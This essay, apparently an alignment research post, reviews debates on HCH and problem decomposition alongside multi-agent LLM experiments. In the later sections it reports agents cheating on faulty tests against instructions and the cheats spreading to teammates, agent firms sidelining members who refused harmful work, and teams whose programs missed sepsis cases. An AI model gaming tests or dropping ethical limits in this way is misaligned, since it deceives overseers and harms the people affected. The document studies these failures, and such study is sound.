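The question at the top has a similar weakness. Wentworth argued that if Hugh's first instructions don't convey what he wants, nobody lower down can repair them, since only Hugh knows what he meant. Collman suggested that Hugh first pass the whole question to a community of copies, who could ask him about anything ambiguous. This should catch some mistakes, and a copy of Hugh is better placed than a stranger to guess what he had in mind. But Wentworth pointed out that an English sentence expresses the thought behind it only imperfectly. Software teams often hear the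 whole problem from their boss and still build the wrong thing. If the tree leaves out an important question, watching it work won't reveal the gap to someone who doesn't know the question either.

Wentworth admitted that this last argument applies just as well to a person thinking alone. He made an exception only for schemes that simulate people reflecting for a very long time, since those should do at least as well as the people would have done anyway. Anyone claiming this exception for HCH would have to show that cutting the reflection into short pieces doesn't make it worse.

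### One piece that won't divide

Some work does divide, as on production lines and in markets for interchangeable goods, and Wentworth never claimed otherwise. He was also much more optimistic about dividing mathematics than about dividing anything that touches the real world. But he argued that a plan for aligning AI requires people to divide every subproblem that comes up, and a single one they can't divide may ruin the whole plan. If the plan involves 1,000 subproblems and each has an independent 99.9% chance of dividing well, the chance that all of them do is only about 37%.

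This is a little too strict. A piece that can't be divided does no harm if one copy can finish it in a single shift, and if one approach to a problem is blocked, another may work. The pieces that cause trouble are those that can't be divided, are too big for one copy, and can't be avoided. Byrnes suggested a possible example, Claude Shannon's invention of information entropy in 1948. The concept was useful and no one had thought of it before, and it's hard to say which subquestions Shannon should have given to others.

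### A million moves without a mistake

AI agents now let researchers test some of these claims without hiring large teams of programmers. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) divided a task about as finely as possible. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to a small language model handled one move: the model received the strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returned the next move and the resulting position.

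At an error rate of one in a thousand, such a chain has practically no chance of getting through a million moves. The system therefore asked for each move several times, until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. It also threw out answers that were badly formatted or unusually long, since these tended to come from a confused model. If the right answer comes up with probability *p* and there is only one wrong rival, the first to lead by *k* votes is right with probability

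pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

With *p* at 0.999 and *k* at 3, a vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves. The chance of a run with no errors is then about 99.9%, and the actual run had none.

This is encouraging for Collman's redundancy. With the same voting rule, the whole tree of 121 people in the transit example would be free of errors 99.99% of the time instead of about 30%. But the rule needs answers that clearly match or differ, and two copies of Hugh estimating a tram's ridership won't write the same report. It also assumes that mistakes are independent and that no wrong answer is more popular than the right one. Even in this very uniform puzzle, a few moves had much higher error rates than the rest for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. If every copy of Hugh misreads a question in the same way, voting makes the misreading look more certain.

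Meyerson and colleagues put the strategy in every prompt to separate carrying out a plan from thinking of one. Their agents therefore did the job of de Prony's bottom tier, and the experiment doesn't test Wentworth's claim about finding new interfaces. Wentworth had already complained in 2022 that the successful papers on this subject used tasks that were easy to divide, with the division written in by hand. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether some important problems have no such division, or have one that no one could find in practice. They began work on agents that propose and vote on ways to split a problem, with promising early results on multiplying large numbers.

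### Which jobs gain from a team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, gave agents more realistic work and let them divide it themselves. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using the same total amount of computing for each. The table shows changes relative to the single agent's success rate for five of the sets. Results were mixed on the sixth, which consisted of command-line jobs.

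| Task | Single agent's success rate | Change with a team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% to +6% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −15% to −2% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | −70% to −39% |

The financial questions split well because separate agents could study the news about a merger, the company's filings and its operations at the same time, and a coordinator could then combine their findings. Crafting has to be done in order because each step changes what is available for the next. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the wall. A team split this work among three agents, one for the recipe, one for the inventory and one for the crafting, even though the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory.

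That is a bad interface, and a model chose it, which supports Wentworth. But a sensible Hugh wouldn't split a three-step job at all, and HCH allows him to answer directly. The teams also used between 58% and 515% more text than the single agent, depending on their design, and because the budgets were equal, every message left less room for thinking. So the losses are evidence about efficiency, which matters for a trained approximation but not for the ideal tree. Collman made roughly the same distinction.

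Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to stop helping once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. If that holds for models stronger than the 2025 models they tested, fewer jobs will be worth dividing as models improve. The threshold is rough, though, because their statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in results.

How a team is arranged matters as well as the task. *OrgAgent* (Wang, Shen et al., 2026) gave agents the job titles of a company, from chief executive to reviewer, and had them work either as a flat team or in a hierarchy. On questions that require combining several facts, GPT-5 mini scored 51 alone, 50 in the flat team and 69 in the hierarchy. The hierarchy used less than half as much text as the flat team but about four times as much as the model alone. On puzzles about long stories, two of the three models did better in the flat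 team. The agents passed the same question around and didn't divide it into parts, so these results are evidence more about ranks and reviewing than about cutting problems into small pieces.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in 29,500 pieces

The largest success so far is in mathematics, where Wentworth expected division to go best. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s. In August 2026 dozens of agents running Anthropic's model Claude began writing a version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. They finished in eleven days. The only mathematics people wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem, though they occasionally commented on priorities. The agents wrote the intermediate statements, checked the statements other agents had written, and proved them.

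They used Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, helped build. It keeps all the statements in one structure that shows which depend on which, so many agents can work at once. The finished proof has 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines of code. Each theorem also has a description in ordinary language, which let agents find and reuse one another's results, which copies in separate branches of plain HCH cannot do.

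A theorem's statement is a nearly ideal interface between agents. One agent can use the theorem without reading its proof, and another can prove it without knowing what it is for. Lean checks that the proof establishes the statement. This answers Wentworth's worry about experts, because someone who knows no number theory can still rely on the check. A badly chosen intermediate statement can waste time, but it can't make the final theorem false. The team also checked the top question, using a program to confirm that its statement of the theorem matched the one in Lean's main library.

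But the agents didn't have to find the main divisions of the problem. Anthropic notes that their plan closely follows Wiles's original proof, so Wiles and the mathematicians he built on did the work that de Prony gave to his top tier. Kevin Buzzard, who has a five-year grant to do the same formalization, says in The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, but a lot about what formalization can now do. That seems to understate the agents' work, since they still had to turn a proof written for experts into tens of thousands of exact statements that fit together. Their success is some evidence against Wentworth's skepticism about finding interfaces, at least where a computer rejects every interface that fails.

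The pieces weren't very small, either. The agents produced about six billion tokens (words or parts of words), or about 200,000 per intermediate theorem, including failed attempts, whereas Ought gave people 400 characters. The proof is therefore better evidence for dividing work among capable agents with a shared record than for dividing it among copies who think for ten minutes and see almost nothing.

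Few jobs have a proof checker like Lean. The financial questions show that division can help without one when the parts barely affect one another and a coordinator can combine the findings. When fixing software, agents could run tests, but teams still did slightly worse than one agent with the same budget, so a partial check isn't enough to make a team worthwhile. None of these experiments covers a job like the transit plan or Byrnes's laser device, where the parts interact strongly and no program can check whether a piece is right. Hugh would have to judge those pieces himself, and Wentworth's objection about experts still applies.

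## Whether well-meaning copies would still fail like a bureaucracy

Even if Hugh can split a problem well, the tree of copies might fail for the same reasons bureaucracies do. The main defense of HCH is that bureaucracies go wrong because their members have different goals, a problem that copies of one person would not have.

### What shared aims would remove

In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019), Wei Dai argued that copies of one highly capable AI, all loyal to the same person, could run much larger parts of the economy than any company does now. Companies stop growing partly because the cost of coordinating employees rises faster than the number of employees, and Dai expected copies to avoid much of that cost.

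In 2022 Dai used a similar argument against Wentworth's claim that HCH would fail as bureaucracies do. The theory of the firm tries to explain why companies do some work themselves and contract out the rest, and in Dai's reading its models all depend on people having different interests. For example, a monopolist who knew the most each buyer would pay could charge each one a penny less and make every worthwhile sale. Because buyers won't reveal this, the monopolist sets one high price and loses some sales that would have benefited both sides. If everyone wanted the same outcome, the buyers would tell the truth. Dai thought that most of the inefficiencies in these models would disappear in the same way, and that it would then be puzzling why large hierarchical firms exist at all.

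Shah made a related point about office politics. He pictured each position in the tree as a trained model that tries to do its task and has none of a person's other desires. But he said that even copies with ordinary human desires would have less politics, because they would be identical. Another commenter added that the copies share only their unselfish values. A Hugh who wants credit wants it for himself, not for the other copies, though a copy who disappears after one answer has little use for it.

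Dai's claim is too strong as a statement about economics. Team theory assumes a shared goal, yet a team's members still lose a great deal when their decisions are tightly connected and they can't talk. The firm in Garicano's model needs ranks only because knowledge takes effort to acquire, although the model doesn't explain why the experts should be employees rather than outside consultants. Shared aims would get rid of lying, haggling and shirking, but members would still need time to share information.

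Arranging copies in a tree reduces the number of communication paths. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (Xian, Gabison et al., 2025) lists the multiplication of these paths among the reasons that large organizations slow down. A group of 121 people has 7,260 pairs, while a tree of 121 copies has only 120 links. But if a copy at the bottom of one branch learns something that matters at the bottom of another, the information has to go up four levels and down four. If each handoff preserves 90% of the information, as in Williamson's example, 43% of it arrives.

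### Prices among people who agree

Wentworth replied that most officials are decent people trying to help, so good intentions can't be what bureaucracies lack. From reading about the theory of the firm, he had also come to think that the hard part was credit assignment, or working out whose contribution made a joint result good or bad. Economists usually treat this as a problem of incentives, but Wentworth thought information mattered at least as much. If a ridership forecast turns out wrong, Hugh has to know which of forty answers to redo, even if all forty copies would willingly admit their mistakes.

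He said the same of prices. A price shows how scarce something is, which is useful even to people who share one goal. Ben Pace, who helps run the organization behind LessWrong, gave the example of his own house. Early in the pandemic, his housemates spent hours each week negotiating rules about takeout food and walks with friends. They replaced the rules with a tax of $1 per "microcovid", a one-in-a-million chance of catching the disease. Someone could then go to a dinner with a one-in-10,000 risk by paying the house $100. The housemates set the rate by adding up what an infection would cost each of them. Although they trusted each other to report honestly, the tax still saved them most of the negotiating.

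The dinner tax is a good but imperfect example, because it aligned incentives as well as conveying information. The person who goes to the dinner enjoys it, while the others bear the risk. Pace's other example is closer to HCH, because the colleagues in it want the same project to succeed. When one asks another to stay late, the other sometimes names a price, and it can be far higher than the asker expected because of a drawback the asker hadn't known about.

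Dai accepted that prices help honest people, but added that people with different interests distort the prices they name, which prevents some good trades. Wentworth thought economists had left a gap by using conflicting goals to explain a mechanism that doesn't need them. Team theory had filled part of that gap decades earlier by working out the value of information to a team with a shared goal, though this doesn't show that the team would end up using prices.

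### Why free labor might not be enough

Dai still wondered why shared aims and free labor wouldn't overcome the problems of real organizations. Working out other people's costs is slow and laborious for a household, but the ideal HCH has an unlimited supply of free workers. Dai was skeptical of HCH for other reasons, but thought Wentworth hadn't answered this question.

Wentworth cited his experience at startups of about 20 people, who mostly shared a goal and weren't trying to grab credit but still had plenty of coordination problems. This is some evidence that a shared goal isn't enough to prevent such problems, but none of those startups had free labor. He also thought that people hide evidence against their own answers by reflex, avoid tests they expect to fail, and blame somebody else's part of the work when a prediction goes wrong. Copies of Hugh would inherit these habits, however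 much they agreed about the goal.

Much like Collman, another commenter suggested devoting nearly all of the tree's work to procedures, checking and training. Wentworth objected that this work looked about as hard as aligning an AI. The same commenter noted that only the width of a tree is easy to increase, since in iterated amplification each added level takes another round of training.

A simpler reason that free labor can't solve every problem is that the Hugh who has to combine the reports still has ten minutes, even if a million extra copies write a million extra reports. The copies can summarize the reports for him, but then the result depends on what the summaries leave out.

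### Messages that survive the climb

Wentworth's most distinctive argument is about memetic selection, in which messages spread because people pass them on, whether or not they are true. Suppose a copy far down the tree ignores his question and writes that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, followed by a gripping argument. The copy above finds it alarming and passes it on, and so does the next. An enormous tree can produce many such messages, and the ones that spread furthest are those that copies are most likely to pass on, even if every copy is doing his honest best.

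An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a million copies at the bottom each send up one finding, and one in 10,000 of these findings, or 100 in total, is alarming and false. Six levels of copies, counting Hugh at the top, decide what to pass on. If each level passes on an alarming finding 90% of the time, about 53 of the 100 get through all six (0.9⁶ ≈ 53%). If each level passes on an ordinary finding 30% of the time, about 730 of the other 999,900 get through (0.3⁶ ≈ 0.07%). The share of findings that are alarming and false would then rise from 0.01% at the bottom to nearly 7% at the top.

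Now suppose each copy investigates alarming messages before passing them on, and catches half of the false ones. If the checks are independent, fewer than one of the 100 gets through all six levels. But the copies are all Hugh, so they may all miss the same half. In that case, the later checks catch nothing new and about 27 still arrive. The result therefore depends more on whether the copies share blind spots than on how hard they check.

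Shah agreed that this kind of selection could become a major problem for HCH, but didn't think there was good real-world evidence that it alone makes teams not worth having. Wentworth was less worried about a society of his own copies, who would form small teams, post bounties on problems and watch for this kind of selection. He would have been much more optimistic still if the copies could run experiments. He was much more pessimistic about copies of most other people, and he distrusted his own confidence because most people probably believe that an office full of themselves would do better.

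AI teams have shown this kind of selection without anybody planning it. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) set up consulting firms staffed by agents that all ran the same model and shared one goal. They based the ten assignments on real cases in which American regulators had penalized companies, so the profitable advice was often harmful. When some agents refused to take part, the others stopped emailing them and sent drafts to agents who were still contributing. The agent that wrote the final proposal was therefore less likely to refuse the job. With Claude Opus 4.1, a single agent scored 2.92 points higher than the teams on a seven-point ethics scale.

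Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested contagion more directly, in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents got programming problems with one faulty test that every correct program failed. Their instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told them to report a problem they couldn't solve. Seven percent of agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated when working alone, but 94% did when a shared record showed a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted". In networks of 256 agents, where the record had no labels, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

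The cheats spread even after they were caught. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record copied the idea. HCH has an advantage here, because a copy who rejects an answer can leave it out of his own. The cheater's persuasion mattered less than Wentworth's story would suggest. A chat message recommending the trick made almost no difference (53 of 84 agents cheated with it and 54 without), while a warning from an honest agent cut the number to 18. The cheat seems to have spread because it visibly worked and the label made it look permitted.

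Giving checkers different information is one way to give them different blind spots. *Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) describes a writing system in which one agent drafts, another compares the draft with the sources, and a third judges the argument without access to the sources. Over 474 tasks, the agent that compared drafts with the sources classified 52% of the drafts it reviewed as fabricated. But the study had no control group, and all the agents came from one model family, so we don't know how many fabrications the checker missed or how a single agent would have done.

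### Who looks after the whole

Refusals account for only about a fifth of the ethics gap that Shen and colleagues found. The researchers attribute much of the rest to agents that focused on a narrow piece of the job and dropped the wider ethical limits. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with some of the same researchers, looked at how this happens.

One of their tasks was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose which goal to favor. Either one agent wrote the whole program, or a manager split the job among eight coders running the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was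 about 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The difference was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and five or less with two weaker models.

The transcripts suggest diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people to help less when other bystanders are present. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed sick patients, and to fix it when they did notice. The table shows how many points each arrangement gained over the plain team across the five models, and how much of that gain remains after adjusting for those three behaviors.

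| Arrangement | Gain in cases caught | Gain left after adjusting |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 4 |
| Team with group chat | 13 | 3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 6 |
| Team with a safety document | 15 | 14 |
| Team with both lead and document | 32 | 12 |

The manager made one coder the safety lead, responsible for the whole system and allowed to change anyone's code. The document, which the manager wrote before splitting the job, seems instead to have made each coder more cautious. Reviews didn't reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap (3 points), and diffusion of responsibility explained the differences less well.

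HCH has one advantage over these teams, because every copy has to combine the answers to his own subquestions, and Hugh at the top is clearly responsible for the result. But making the manager responsible and having coders report concerns upward didn't close the gap when Srinivasan and colleagues tried it. Their safety lead could test the finished program and repair any part of it. Hugh can test the whole result, but in plain HCH he can't go back to the copy who made a mistake.

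A job title alone probably does little. Chen, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, moved the label "accountable" between members of otherwise identical teams. When the team voted or debated, average accuracy barely changed, but those procedures ignore the label, so the small differences are mostly noise. When the accountable agent wrote the final answer, moving the label raised the score from 0.34 to 0.42 on questions that combine several facts. However, moving the label also meant that a different model wrote the answer, which would make no difference among identical copies. The samples were also tiny, with ten questions per condition and three repeats.

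### Identical agents and divided loyalties

Copies can fail because they are identical. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, had agents send jobs to two simulated servers. In one test, nine agents had one round left. Server A could finish six jobs and server B two, and a shared record showed that A had just come back into service. In all 24 runs with Claude Haiku 5.5, all nine agents chose A, so three jobs failed while B sat idle. Selfishness doesn't explain this, since any one agent that switched to B would certainly have succeeded. With two other models, the requests spread out when each agent was given a different number, even without instructions about it.

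A copy of Hugh who hands out work can avoid this by telling one helper to use A and another to use B. It is harder to avoid when he asks for ideas. If he asks a hundred copies for the most promising approach to the transit plan, they may all suggest the same one.

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied the opposite case, in which the agents have different loyalties. Each agent served its own user, and the users shared a scarce resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. A single coordinator serving all the users usually did better. In the computing task, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible value, while the coordinator achieved 64%. This fits Dai's premise, but the teams also split the information among their agents, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the loss came from divided loyalty.

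The remedies suggest that much of the failure didn't come from conflicting interests. In one task, four agents competed to get code fixes approved before a deadline, and Opus 5 teams achieved 81% of the possible value against the coordinator's 92%. When every agent knew the release manager's order of priority and a team lead announced which fix to drop, the teams reached 97%, although each agent still served its own user. When agents arranged group meals and trips, one user's request had nearly always been sent to the agent placing the order, but that agent had it in view only 47% to 67% of the time when it committed. Forcing agents to read their messages before ordering fixed 73% of the Opus 5 runs that had failed, while running them again without that change fixed 46%. Larger computing teams also had a smaller share of agents that ever acted. With Claude Sonnet 5, that share fell from 66%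 in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

### How far this applies to Hugh

Developers train these agents to follow instructions closely, not to imitate a particular thoughtful person, so a coding agent that ignores a fault outside its assigned module may just be doing as asked. Hugh, however, would know that the person above him is also Hugh and would want to hear about the fault. Contagion also varies widely between models. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. Because everyone in the tree is a copy of Hugh, whether anyone objects depends on whether Hugh is the sort of person who would.

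The evidence applies better to iterated amplification than to the ideal tree, because in practice trained models would fill most of the positions. Failures caused by how information is split should carry over best. Even a well-meaning copy who sees only one module can't notice that the whole program misses sick patients, and one who hasn't received a message can't act on it.

Whether copies imitate their teammates depends on what they can see. In plain HCH the branches can't see each other, which would block most of the spread that Vaid measured. Short memories may help too. Among agents who had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those whose first record was empty. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, 39% cheated. In strong HCH, pointers could carry both bad tricks and warnings further. In Vaid's unlabeled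 teams of six with one cheater, a single warning reduced the number who cheated from 61 of 80 to 12.
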